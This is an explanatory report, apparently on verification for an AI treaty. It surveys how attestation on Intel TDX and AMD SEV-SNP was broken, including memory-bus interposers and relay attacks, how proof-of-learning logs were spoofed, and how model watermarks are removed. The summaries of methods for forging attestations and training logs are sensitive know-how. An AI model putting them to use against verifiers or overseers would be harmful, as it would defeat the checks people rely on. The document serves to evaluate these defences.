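Further attacks exploited the same weakness. In Staleus, the hypervisor changes a setting so that the security processor reads outdated values from memory while newer ones are still in the main processor's caches. Schlüter and Shinde used this to alter the records behind a virtual machine's attestation on Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips. They told AMD in September 2025, and AMD agreed the attack was in scope. *Mior* (2026) describes another redirection, which makes the security processor read from and write to a device the attacker controls. Khandelwal reports in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* that Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS and can fake attestation reports.

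*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* traces this family of attacks to AMD's decision to design the Infinity Fabric for speed and flexibility, which was reasonable when everyone trusted the BIOS and hypervisor. Confidential computing treats both as potential attackers, but they kept much of their control over the fabric. The fabric's settings are spread across dozens of components, too many to test exhaustively, so fixing one attack route gives little assurance that no others exist.

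SEV-SNP did address one weakness of the original SEV. In 2019, an attacker could load old, faulty firmware onto a first-generation chip, extract the chip's key, and keep using it after AMD had fixed the fault. Under SEV-SNP, each chip derives a different attestation key for every firmware version. An attacker who exploits an old version should get only that version's key, which a verifier can refuse.

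*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers defeated this defence using only software on AMD's Milan chips, the first to offer SEV-SNP. They searched AMD's past security bulletins for usable flaws and chose one from 2021. Because such bulletins rarely give enough detail for an attack, they reverse-engineered the old firmware to find the flaw. They installed that firmware through the server's built-in remote management controller, without opening the case, and obtained the root seed from which the chip derives its keys. Anyone with the seed can also produce the key for the newest firmware, so it no longer helps for the verifier to insist on up-to-date machines.

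Attackers also keep finding gaps in earlier fixes. Skyfall, made public with Mior in November 2026, leaks data from SEV-SNP virtual machines by combining a new observation about AMD's caches with gaps in the fixes for an older group of attacks. *SKYFALL* reports no forged attestation, so the attack counts as a partial break.

TDX's cleaner record against software forgery may partly reflect how hard it is to study. Schlüter and colleagues also considered attacking Intel's chips, but found that Intel's procedure for checking the processor's internal network was proprietary and undocumented. They worked on AMD's because AMD had published documentation and open-source code. A state's intelligence service would have more time and money to reverse-engineer Intel's procedure, and it wouldn't publish what it found.

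### What Google found when Intel invited it in

The best evidence about undiscovered flaws in TDX comes from a review done with Intel's cooperation. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues examined TDX 1.5 for Google in the second and third quarters of 2025 (*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, 2026). Live migration moves a running virtual machine from one server to another, which cloud companies need for maintenance. Intel added 34,862 lines of code to the TDX firmware to support this and another feature.

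Google's team had the source code, help from Intel, a machine for testing attacks and AI tools for searching code and specifications. The team found five vulnerabilities, which affected the version then in production unless the report states otherwise. Four could leak the TDX firmware's confidential memory. The fifth let the hypervisor fully compromise a protected virtual machine. Intel fixed all five before Google published its findings in February 2026, and Google saw no evidence that anyone had used them against its customers.

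This counts in favour of Intel's process, because Intel repaired the flaws before the public warning, whereas SGX users had waited months for some repairs. But customers were already using the product when the flaws were found. Earlier reviews by Google and Microsoft had also found vulnerabilities, and each new feature adds code that nobody has tested for long. A survival time counted from January 2023 therefore overstates how much testing the current version has had. The 2026 review also left out side channels and the code that checks the processor's configuration, which Intel did not make available.

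A verifier could require this kind of review before relying on a chip, but it would still have to decide how to count the fifth flaw. Google says the flaw allows complete control over a virtual machine, which is worse than a small leak, but does not report a forged attestation. The flaw is a partial break by the criterion used for SGX, though a prover might use it, like CacheWarp, to interfere with monitoring software after the initial check.

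### Why server chips dropped two protections

The physical attacks of 2025 and 2026 exploited weaknesses that designers had knowingly accepted. SGX on personal computers had stronger memory encryption than the server chips that followed it, which guarantee neither non-repeating encryption nor freshness.

Non-repeating encryption produces different scrambled text each time the same value is stored. Server chips instead use AES-XTS, which always produces the same scrambled text for the same value at the same address. An eavesdropper who can see the memory traffic can't read it directly but can notice repetitions. An eavesdropper who can also make the machine store known values can record the scrambled text for each one, then identify secret values by matching their scrambled text against that record.

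Freshness means that the processor can check whether the data it reads are the latest version. Without it, an attacker can replace a new encrypted value with an old one, which still decrypts correctly because the processor once wrote it. For example, if a protected record has changed from "access allowed" to "access denied", an attacker can restore the earlier version without knowing the encryption key.

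Early SGX provided both guarantees by keeping a counter for every 64-byte block of memory and changing it with each write. It used the counter in the encryption, so that repeated values looked different once encrypted, and checked it to tell whether a block was current. To protect the counters, SGX arranged them in a tree whose top stayed inside the processor. This design required extra storage and added memory traffic whenever the program read or wrote protected data.

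This was practical for small enclaves. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel moved to repeating encryption to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte, or from about 8 million 64-byte blocks to about 17 billion. A cloud server running large virtual machines or an AI model can't work within 512 megabytes. Designers had learned from SGX that customers wanted more memory, and to provide it they removed a protection that SGX had offered against the machine's owner.

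### Four attacks with interposers

An interposer is a small circuit board that an attacker places between the processor and a memory module. Passive interposers only monitor the traffic between the two, while active ones alter it to interfere with what the memory stores.

| Attack | Made public | Memory | What the interposer does | Cost of equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Listens | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation keys |
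| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Redirects memory accesses | About $50 | Reading and changing SGX memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Listens | Under $1,000 | SGX and TDX attestation keys |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Drops writes | $159 | Forged TDX attestations |

WireTap exploited encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, and Battering RAM made two addresses lead to the same place in memory. Both worked on servers with DDR4, the older of the two common types of server memory. DDR5 is faster and uses a different command format, so owners of newer machines could still hope that such attacks would be impractical on them.

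TEE.fail ended much of that hope within weeks. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work had put the cost of monitoring memory traffic at around $170,000, but they did it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Their equipment could monitor only one memory channel, so they altered the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel. They then extracted the key that an Intel machine uses to certify its attestation keys, even though the machine was fully updated and had Intel's trusted status. With that key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report, including reports for software running with no protection.

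The attack also worked against AMD's Zen 5 processors. In response to earlier attacks based on repetition, AMD had added a feature called Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from seeing a virtual machine's encrypted memory. It doesn't stop someone from intercepting data on the wires. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine, even though the software was written to avoid revealing secrets through timing.

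Secret Network, the blockchain that lost its master key to an SGX attack in 2022, was among the victims. This time the researchers took a key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the new master key. After three years of repairs, Intel again treated such machines as trusted, but the network still depended on a single secret held in many places.

TEE.fail's old laboratory equipment forced the researchers to slow down the memory, which would make it harder for an attacker to stay hidden. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) removed this disadvantage with a board that runs at the memory's normal speed and takes minutes to install. The $159 covers the parts for one device in a batch of ten, but not research or assembly. A state could easily pay for both, and the team has released its designs.

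DDRop exploits the lack of freshness protection. The interposer makes the memory discard selected writes without the processor detecting it, so old contents stay in place. When TDX's firmware tries to set up a clean table of memory addresses, the attacker drops those writes, which leaves a specially prepared earlier table in place. This gives the attacker's own virtual machine access to memory that should be out of reach, including the record of the software that virtual machine started with. After the attacker overwrites that record, Intel's genuine firmware issues a valid report that describes a trusted program.

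The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first active attack of its kind on DDR5. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD was more limited and that a simple software patch is not feasible.

After Battering RAM, Intel had recommended a stronger memory setting, cryptographic integrity, as additional protection against attacks that redirect addresses. DDRop works differently, so the advice was not wrong. The setting blocks DDRop's attacks on other people's virtual machines, but a person can still forge the attestation of a virtual machine they launched themselves. The setting is therefore an improvement for a cloud customer afraid of spying, but a treaty verifier has more reason to worry about the remaining forgery, because a cheating state would be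 lying about its own workload.

### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

Chuang and colleagues bypassed Nvidia's confidential mode in October 2025 without extracting a key from an Nvidia chip. A GPU depends on the server's main processor to protect the virtual machine that uses it. Once they could forge the TDX part of the evidence, they could present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They ran AI workloads without TEE protection while passing the checks of an application that was supposed to require it.

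Other AI chips also depend on the host processor's security. In November 2026 AMD announced that its processors would host Google's first cloud TPU system with hardware-based confidential computing. TPUs are Google's own AI chips, and the new system uses AMD's SEV in the host processor. Each additional component that such a system relies on gives a forger another place to attack, however strong the AI chip's own protection.

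Attestation can also mislead a verifier when all the chips work as intended. TLS is the protocol that encrypts ordinary web connections, and attested TLS adds an attestation from the computer at the other end. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) summarised research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on relay attacks that divert these connections. The user checks a legitimate server's attestation but ends up encrypting data to a malicious server. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attacks.

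The affected systems included Meta's Private Processing service for WhatsApp. Engineers who set internet standards are now using formal verification (mathematical proof that a protocol has the promised properties) in their work on attested TLS. Until they succeed, a verifier should not assume that a valid report came from the machine at the other end of the connection. A state could keep a few compliant servers to respond to inspectors' checks and do its prohibited work elsewhere.

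Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) propose a partial remedy in *Proof of Cloud*. Ordinary attestation does not show where a processor is, so their system combines it with a second signed report from a security chip in the same server, certified by the cloud company. They built it on Google Cloud and proved that it stops an attacker from combining reports from different machines, assuming, among other things, that the cloud company protects its own buildings and issues honest certificates.

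### Does physical access count?

Intel and AMD say that interposer attacks are outside their threat models. In its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel cited its 2021 paper on the limits of this type of encryption. Intel says the encryption offers limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access, and no protection against tampering or the replay of old data. It did not plan to issue a formal vulnerability number. AMD took the same position on TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigation. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop.

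This is a reasonable position for a company that sells processors to cloud providers. A bank renting a server from a large provider may fear a dishonest administrator or a hacked hypervisor much more than someone opening the case, and the provider would lose a lot of business if customers caught it tampering. Intel also published the limitation years before anyone exploited it. Operators such as Secret Network, which let strangers join with machines in their own homes, were relying on physical protection that Intel had not promised.

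DDRop answers that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which has access to its own servers. A technician could install an interposer in one short visit, and the rest of the attack then runs as software. Someone could also plant one before the server is delivered, or a government could compel the provider to let its agents in.

The vendors' argument largely fails under a treaty, because the prover controls the machines. A cloud provider's reputation protects the customer because the provider is a third party with nothing to gain from fraud, but a state checking another state's data centres has no such third party. For the verifying state, the first full break of TDX came in October 2025, two years and nine months after launch, and that of SEV-SNP came in August 2021.

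The exclusion could become realistic again if inspectors controlled access to the machines. Intel suggests that those relying on attestation find out who physically protects each platform, and notes that owners can identify their platforms by certificate. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from individual processors known to be in secure places. Inspectors could list those processors, but they would have to look inside the servers before sealing them, in case an interposer had already been installed. They would also have to keep checking, because DDRop takes minutes to install and doesn't slow the memory.

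Even a good inspection regime would not remove the weakness. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change the memory encryption in existing processors. An SGX verifier could wait for a repair and then reject machines that lacked it, but every TDX server sold so far will remain open to this kind of attack until someone replaces it.

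## How quickly was proof-of-learning spoofed?

Jia and colleagues published proof-of-learning in March 2021. On 21 August, about five months later, a team at Zhejiang University in China announced that it had spoofed the scheme. The designers disputed the attack, but in August 2022, 17 months after their original paper, they published attacks of their own that took much less computation. The researchers needed only a copy of the finished model, some ordinary graphics processors and the published rules of the check, and did not have to tamper with hardware or control anyone's server.

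### How the check works

The prover draws the model's starting weights at random and states which distribution they came from. The log contains the checkpoints, the record of which data the prover used, a digital signature of that data, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The prover then encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, so that nobody can copy it and claim to have had it first.

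The verifier first runs a statistical test of whether the starting weights look random. Otherwise, a thief could start from the stolen model, train it a little further and claim that the starting weights had been drawn at random. Jia and colleagues found that a model failed this test after seven training steps or fewer on average, when it could do little better than guess. A prover who openly builds on an existing model must also supply a valid log for that model.

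Next, the verifier finds the largest jumps between neighbouring checkpoints in each pass through the data. It confirms the signatures on the data behind each one, repeats the steps and compares its own weights, W′, with the logged weights, W. It accepts the jump if

d(W′, W) ≤ δ

where d is a measure of the distance between two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance. If any of the selected jumps fails, the verifier rejects the whole log.

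The tolerance is needed because computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, explain that machine-learning software runs quick tests to find the fastest method for its hardware, and different methods add numbers in different orders.

These differences are tiny at first but accumulate. Jia and colleagues measured them as a share of the distance between two independently trained models. The difference was about 0.1 per cent after repeating a single step, and 95.5 per cent after repeating all 78,000 steps of a training run on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The repeated run ended almost as far from the original as an independently trained model, despite using the same starting weights and the same data in the same order.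 Software settings that suppress randomness cut the difference to 57 per cent, but they slowed training and made the model less accurate. The verifier therefore has to check short stretches, with a tolerance larger than any difference honest retraining would produce and smaller than the distance between independently trained models.

Even a selective check can take a lot of computation. Each pass through the data in these experiments took 390 steps. If the prover saves a checkpoint every 100 steps and the verifier checks one jump between checkpoints per pass, the verifier repeats about 26 per cent of the training. Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest jumps because honest training usually produces small ones, and they expected a faked log to contain some that were conspicuously large.

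"Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" claimed that a spoof would take at least as much computation, on average, as honest training. It supported this claim by considering how a thief might cheat. Working backwards from the finished model would take at least one training step's worth of computation for every step reversed. Steering a new training run towards the stolen weights would require unusual training rules that the verifier could reject. These arguments give reason to expect that some shortcuts fail, but they do not prove that no shortcut exists.

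### The August 2021 attack

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged a training log for a stolen model. They filled the log with closely spaced checkpoints leading from a random-looking start to the stolen model. They also altered the training images, too slightly for a person to see, so that training on them changed the model very little. When the verifier repeated the steps, the weights barely moved, but the next checkpoint was already within the tolerance. The log passed because the verifier checks only whether the weights end up close enough to the next checkpoint, not whether the model learnt anything on the way.

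The team tested the attack on three image-recognition networks from the ResNet family, each with a different dataset. A fake log with too few steps could fail the check, while one with too many took longer to produce than honest training. According to the paper's April 2022 revision, the best method succeeded with 1,000 to 6,000 steps on CIFAR-10, 1,500 to 4,000 on CIFAR-100, which has more categories, and 500 to 18,000 on ten categories from the larger ImageNet dataset. If computation rises in proportion to the number of steps, the shortest successful spoofs required roughly 17, 38 and 3 per cent of the work of honest training on the three datasets, in that order.

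The attack also succeeded in two tests under more realistic conditions. In the first, the attackers used different images from the honest trainer's, so a verifier could not catch them by looking for altered copies. In the second, they produced the spoof on the weakest of four processors in less time than honest training took on the strongest.

A more ambitious version of the attack failed. It was meant to alter one batch of images so that a single training step would produce the stolen model, but on CIFAR-10 the resulting error was about eight times that of an honest log. Fang and colleagues later suggested that this was because each CIFAR-10 image contains only 3,072 numbers, far too few to control an update to 270,000 weights.

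### The designers' reply

In May 2022, Fang and colleagues, who included designers of the scheme, argued that the attack worked only because Zhang's team had chosen convenient settings. One was the 100-step spacing between checkpoints, which required a loose tolerance. With ten-step spacing, the attack failed on CIFAR-100. Fang's team also noticed that the errors in Zhang's honest logs were about ten times smaller than those in the original paper, which suggested that Zhang's team had created and checked its logs on the same machine. A real attacker would not usually have access to the verifier's machine.

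The original paper weakens the objection about spacing, because it discusses spacing largely as a way to save storage. It also reports acceptable errors when the prover saves the weights only about once per pass through the training data, or every 390 steps. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter setting. The objection about machines leaves some doubt about how well the spoof would work on different hardware, but Zhang's team compared fake and honest logs under the same conditions. Using a second machine would increase the errors in honest logs too, and the verifier would have to loosen the tolerance to accept them.

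August 2021 is therefore the better date for the first full break of proof-of-learning as published, which means the scheme survived about five months. If the designers' tighter settings are taken as the real protocol, the break came in August 2022, after 17 months.

In their reply, Fang and colleagues also conceded several weaknesses. The verifier could not confirm the training settings the prover reported, even though it used them to set the tolerance. A prover who knew how the verifier chose jumps could also make it choose ones that would pass. Fang and colleagues nevertheless thought these problems were "easily addressed" if the prover published only a hash of the training data, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the data. Zhang's method needed training images to alter, and publishing only a hash would keep those images from the thief.

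### Much cheaper attacks in August 2022

Three months later, all seven original designers and Congyu Fang published two attacks that defeated that remedy and did not require the training data.

In the infinitesimal update attack, the prover again submits a series of closely spaced checkpoints but reports a learning rate close to zero. When the verifier repeats the steps at that rate, the weights hardly change whatever the data, so the prover can log random data. The prover no longer has to find suitable alterations to the images, which was the computationally demanding part of Zhang's method. Fang and colleagues calculate that each fake checkpoint takes less computation than running the model once on a batch of data, and that each step of honest training takes about three times as much as that single run. The spoof therefore takes about one three-hundredth of the computation of honest training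 when checkpoints are 100 steps apart, and about one-thirtieth at the ten-step spacing that had stopped Zhang's attack.

The designers tested this attack on the networks and the two CIFAR datasets from their original paper. It succeeded even when the verifier repeated every step in the log, so checking more steps would not have helped.

The other attack exploited the rule that the verifier checks only the largest jumps in each pass. The spoofer does a small amount of real training per pass, using a high learning rate to produce a few large jumps, and fakes everything in between. The verifier checks the large jumps and finds them valid. The spoofer has to do only about as much training as the verifier repeats, so reducing the verifier's work also makes cheating easier. In the experiment, the spoofer knew that the verifier would check five jumps per pass. A verifier who secretly checked a sixth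 would have caught the fraud.

| Made public | Attack | What the attacker needed | Cost compared with honest training | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Altered training images | The finished model and suitable images | Roughly 3 to 38 per cent | A small error on repetition shows that training took place |
| August 2022 | Infinitesimal updates | The finished model | About 0.3 per cent with checkpoints 100 steps apart | One fixed tolerance is safe for steps of every size |
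| August 2022 | Faking the unchecked steps | The finished model and the number of checks | About the cost of the verifier's own check | The largest jumps are a fair sample of the whole log |

Fang and colleagues also tried to repair the rule by making the tolerance proportional to the size of each update, so that a tiny update had to match very closely and could not point in the wrong direction. This stopped Zhang's attack and both of their own. It shows that the original rule's flaws could have been avoided, but only for attacks that the designers already knew about.

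### Why a secure version needs better theory

After two rounds of attacks, the designers of proof-of-learning concluded that nobody could currently prove any version of it secure, because a proof would require answers to open questions about how neural networks learn.

One of these questions is how much noise a verifier should tolerate. Fang and colleagues proved that, for any share of honest steps a verifier wants to accept, there is a tightest tolerance that accepts that share. It is hard to find, because the noise depends on the processor, the software and the current state of the model. Even this tolerance may be loose enough to let in fakes, in which case the verifier must either reject honest provers or accept dishonest ones.

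Checking only a sample of a training run's log raises a similar problem. It is as good as checking the whole log only if an error anywhere in the log would show up in the sample. Nobody knows how to choose such a sample, or whether one smaller than the whole log always exists.

Theorists do not know whether a thief who has a neural network's finished weights can produce a valid log, in which every step is real training, with less work than the original trainer. Training a simple model always leads to the same best set of weights, but training a neural network can lead to many different sets, and the thief would know which one to aim for.

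The experiments favour the defender on this last point. Fang and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random choices, and the resulting models' weights were further from each other than from zero. When they tried to steer a new model towards a stolen one, none of the individual training examples they tested moved it closer. Reordering the data was therefore unlikely to help, and specially made data did not get the model close enough either. The successful attacks all relied on steps that were not real training. But the scheme's security partly depends on gaps in learning theory that machine-learning researchers are trying to close, and its designers warn that progress there could eventually provide a shortcut.

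Some version of proof-of-learning could still be secure even without a proof of its security. Much everyday encryption also relies on problems that nobody has proved to be hard, but mathematicians have tried to solve those problems for decades, and proof-of-learning has no comparable history. Fang and colleagues suggest relying more on established cryptography, for example by making the prover commit to its data before it knows what the verifier will check.

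### Can a developer disguise its training data?

A treaty verifier would need to catch a state that had trained a model itself but lied about the data. Researchers were considering such uses by March 2023. That month, *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* mentioned a regulator as a possible verifier, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring large training runs, assumed a protocol similar to proof-of-learning. The original protocol had been publicly broken at least seven months earlier.

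In the relevant attack, data forging, the developer takes a genuine training log and replaces some of the examples with others that would have changed the weights in almost the same way. A method proposed by Thudi and colleagues draws many batches of permitted examples at random and keeps the one whose effect on the weights is closest to the original batch's. If the verifier accepts the altered log, the developer can appear to prove, without retraining the model, that it never used the forbidden data.

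Researchers disagree about whether this works. Thudi and colleagues proved that a good enough match almost certainly exists if the batches are large enough. They and later teams treated the remaining errors as indistinguishable from hardware noise. Baluta and colleagues replied that a verifier should accept no error, because computer arithmetic gives the same answer under the same conditions. They also proved that the existing methods could not produce a perfect match.

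Suliman and colleagues consider Baluta's standard reasonable only when the verifier has the original hardware and software, which it often lacks. They therefore measured how much noise honest repetition produces in several kinds of neural network, including transformers, the type behind today's language models. The errors left by existing forging methods were often several orders of magnitude larger than this noise. A verifier that set its tolerance to match the measured noise would easily catch such forgeries.

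This is the most convincing evidence in the dispute, because the earlier teams had not justified the size of the errors they left. On current evidence, data forging is not a full break against a careful verifier, though it might fool one that used a loose tolerance. A better forging method could change this. Suliman and colleagues show that infinitely many batches may produce exactly the same update if pixels can take any value. In real images, pixel values must be whole numbers from 0 to 255, and finding a valid batch under that restriction seems very hard. The team suspects that it is computationally infeasible even for simple models, but has not proved it.

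### Schemes proposed since the breaks

Designers have responded by tightening the original check, replacing it or turning to cryptography.

| Made public | Scheme | What the verifier checks | Evidence about its security |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Proof-of-training-data | Whether the model briefly memorised the claimed data, with some steps repeated | Caught earlier attacks in its designers' tests |
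| March 2024 | Training with controlled rounding | Whether a repeated run matches exactly | Exact matches on three types of graphics processor |
| May 2025 | Chained watermarks | Whether each stage carries a mark derived from the one before | Argument that earlier attacks do not apply |
| By June 2026 | Zero-knowledge proofs of training | A mathematical proof of the computation | Prototypes |
| By June 2026 | Fingerprint audits of AI services | Whether a service's answers match the promised model | Spoofing attack published |

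Only fingerprint audits have a clear published break. The other schemes should count as untested, because it is unclear whether anyone outside their design teams has seriously tried to break them.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a harder goal than proof-of-learning, which needed to stop only cheats who did less work than honest training requires. Its scheme, proof-of-training-data, is meant to stop anyone with a feasible amount of computing power from misreporting the training data, and this adversary more closely resembles a state. The prover commits beforehand to a random seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so it cannot choose either to suit a later lie.

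The verifier then uses the fact that a model briefly does unusually well on examples it has just trained on. If the log places certain examples between two checkpoints, the model should improve more on those examples by the later checkpoint than on examples it has never trained on. Testing a small sample takes so little computation that the verifier can check every stretch of the log, leaving no unchecked stretches for a spoofer to fake. Choi and colleagues found the effect in GPT-2 and in the Pythia language models, and it was clearer in a Pythia model with a billion parameters than in one with 70 million. Their checks added as little as 1.3 per cent to the computation used for training and caught all the practical attacks on proof-of-learning published by then.

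The team acknowledges that the checks are "not provably robust" and would miss a prover who changed only a few examples, and it invited others to look for new attacks. The verifier must also see the training data and the weights, which a government would be reluctant to hand over. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests avoiding this by running the checks on a computing cluster that cannot communicate with the outside world and keeps no data afterwards. The verifier would receive only hashes before the checks run.

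*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) described a way to remove the noise that had made a tolerance necessary. The trainer calculates at a higher precision than it needs, rounds the intermediate results and records how it rounded the doubtful cases. An auditor who repeats the training and follows this record gets exactly the same weights. The method worked on three types of Nvidia graphics processor, for an image network and a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

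Repeating the training exactly would defeat the infinitesimal update attack, because the verifier could reject any checkpoint that differed from its own result. It would also let a verifier apply Baluta's strict standard to forged data without the original hardware. But the verifier still has to repeat the training, and the models in these tests were tiny by current standards.

*PoLO* (2025) does not require the verifier to repeat any training. It divides training into stages and puts a watermark in the model at each one, derived from the stage before. The verifier looks for the right watermark and checks that the model still performs its task well. The paper argues that earlier spoofs no longer apply because they targeted the repeated training. This argument is sound for those spoofs, but it does not rule out attacks on the new check. The scheme's security now depends on how hard the watermarks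 are to forge, and some earlier watermarks have proved forgeable.

Zero-knowledge proofs offer a stronger guarantee. They let a prover show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs, so a developer could in principle prove facts about its training while keeping its data and model secret. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues had already considered cryptographic proofs of the whole computation as a defense against their own attack, but they expected the overhead to be overwhelming.

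The main obstacle is still the amount of computation required. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes training as much harder to prove than inference, the running of a finished model, because training takes longer, involves random choices and requires far more computation. Garg and colleagues have built a prototype to measure which parts of training take the most computation to prove. ZkAudit has the developer commit to its data and weights and prove that the weights were trained on that data. Auditors can then ask for further facts about either. Confidential-PROFITT can prove that a developer followed fairness rules, but only for decision trees, which are much simpler than neural networks. These systems avoid the loose tolerances that let attackers spoof proof-of-learning, though cryptographic schemes can fail in other ways.

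Jia and colleagues had left inference out of their protocol, partly because methods for checking it already existed. Customers of AI companies now have a reason to want such checks, since a company could charge for its best model and secretly supply a cheaper one. A fingerprint audit sends the service a set of questions and tests whether the answers look like those of the promised model. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) proves that a cheaper model cannot imitate a better one perfectly on every input. But a real customer can ask only a limited number of questions and often judges the answers crudely. Under those limits, the paper calls spoofing "locally trivial", especially when the questions are simple and similar.

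The weakness is similar to the one in proof-of-learning's choice of jumps, where the cheat had to behave honestly only where the verifier checked. A treaty inspectorate could ask many more questions than a subscriber and judge the answers more carefully. But it would have to keep the questions varied and hard to predict, or the prover could prepare for them.

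## How long do model watermarks survive removal attempts?

Outside researchers have removed most published model watermarks a few months to about two years after the designs appeared. The longest gaps were about four years. The attacks usually needed few resources, and removing marks hidden in a model's weights took no data and no training. One design for language models, published in May 2025, still works after an independent attack, but it badly damages some of the marked model's text.

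### How developers embed and check a mark

A verifier checks a white-box mark by reading the suspect model's weights or the signals passing between its neurons. Uchida and colleagues published the first scheme of this kind in 2017, for image-recognition networks. The developer chooses one layer of the network and a secret grid of random numbers, A. Multiplying A by the layer's averaged weights, w, gives a list of numbers, and the sign of each number encodes one bit of the hidden message:

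bit i = 1 if (A·w)ᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

An ordinary network would produce random bits, so the developer adds a penalty for wrong bits to the error that training minimizes. Training then shifts the weights until the right message comes out. DeepSigns, published in 2019, instead hides its message in how neurons respond to certain images.

A verifier can check for a black-box watermark just by sending the model questions, because the mark appears in its answers. The developer trains the model to give particular wrong answers to a few secret inputs, called a trigger set. In 2018, a team including IBM researchers proposed three kinds of trigger: photographs with a logo added, photographs with a fixed pattern of noise, and pictures unrelated to the model's task. For example, a model that identifies animals might learn to label every picture of a car as the same animal. Also in 2018, Adi and colleagues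 used abstract images with random labels.

An unmarked model will match part of any message by chance, so the verifier needs a threshold. Lukas and colleagues found that the papers behind the eleven schemes they tested gave no method for setting one, so they set their own by checking 20 to 30 unmarked models against 100 random keys. For Uchida's scheme, about 58 per cent of the bits have to match, because guessing gets half of them right. For the logo scheme on CIFAR-10, 7 per cent is enough, because an unmarked model rarely gives the chosen wrong label. These thresholds allow a false match about one time in twenty. A government accusing another would want far fewer false matches, so it would need a higher threshold, which would leave the attacker less of the mark to erase.

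Marks in generated text or images identify a system's output, not the model that produced it. In the text scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key divides the vocabulary into green and red words at each step, and the software makes the green ones more likely. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) gives the test as z = (G − γL) / √(γ(1 − γ)L), where L is the number of words, G is the number of green ones and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. If γ is a quarter, 200 words should contain about 50 green ones by chance. Finding 80 would give a z of 4.9, which is very unlikely to be luck. Someone running a stolen model can skip this step, so the mark does not help to trace stolen weights unless the developer has trained the model itself to favour green words.

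### What the attacker has to preserve

Lukas's study counted a removal as successful only if the model lost at most five percentage points of accuracy. It set no limit on computation but recorded how much each attack used, to show whether removal took less than retraining. On a single graphics processor, training an unmarked model took one hour for CIFAR-10 and 100 hours for ImageNet. The study also limited the attacker to a third of the labelled data, since an attacker with plenty of it could train a model instead of stealing one.

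In *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023) also count needing to know the watermark as a drawback of a removal attack. An attack that works on any watermarked model is more worrying than one that requires the thief to find out which scheme the developer used.

### Attacks on marks in responses

*On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (Shafieinejad, Wang et al., June 2019) attacked the trigger-set schemes of the previous year. The designers of those schemes had argued that stealing a model would take too many resources. One team cited research in which copying a small network from its answers took 100 questions per parameter. At that rate, copying the 460,000-parameter network in the 2019 experiments would have taken 46 million questions, but the attackers needed 50,000.

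The attackers sent the marked model ordinary unlabelled images and trained a new model on its answers. The copy did not learn the mark because none of those images triggered it. This method needed no labelled data, but it was computationally inefficient. When the attackers also had the model's weights, they could remove the mark up to 17 times faster, still without labelled data or the secret inputs that trigger it, so that version is clearly a full break.

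Two broader studies followed in 2021. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, tested 11 trigger-set schemes against six known attacks. The attacker had the stolen model and half of a test set that did not overlap with the training data. Every scheme failed against at least two of the attacks, but one attack that worked on all 11 only adds the thief's own mark beside the owner's, so the result is weaker than it sounds. The team then designed three attacks for a thief who knows how the developer made the secret images but has not seen them. These attacks broke all 11 schemes and hid the models' true ownership.

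Lukas and colleagues tested white-box and black-box watermarks with attacks drawn from a survey of 29 methods. They assumed the attacker knew which scheme the developer used but not its settings, and they let each side choose its best settings from a fixed range. None of the eleven schemes was robust. On CIFAR-10, removal lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by at most two points, except for entangled watermarks, where the drop was three points.

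No single attack removed every watermark, but combinations of attacks did. The most widely effective attack was transfer learning, in which the thief takes a model trained for another purpose and adapts it using the watermarked model's answers. This took about 40 per cent of the original training time on CIFAR-10 and 25 per cent on ImageNet. The data requirement was more demanding, at about 5,000 unlabelled images for CIFAR-10 and at least 500,000 for ImageNet.

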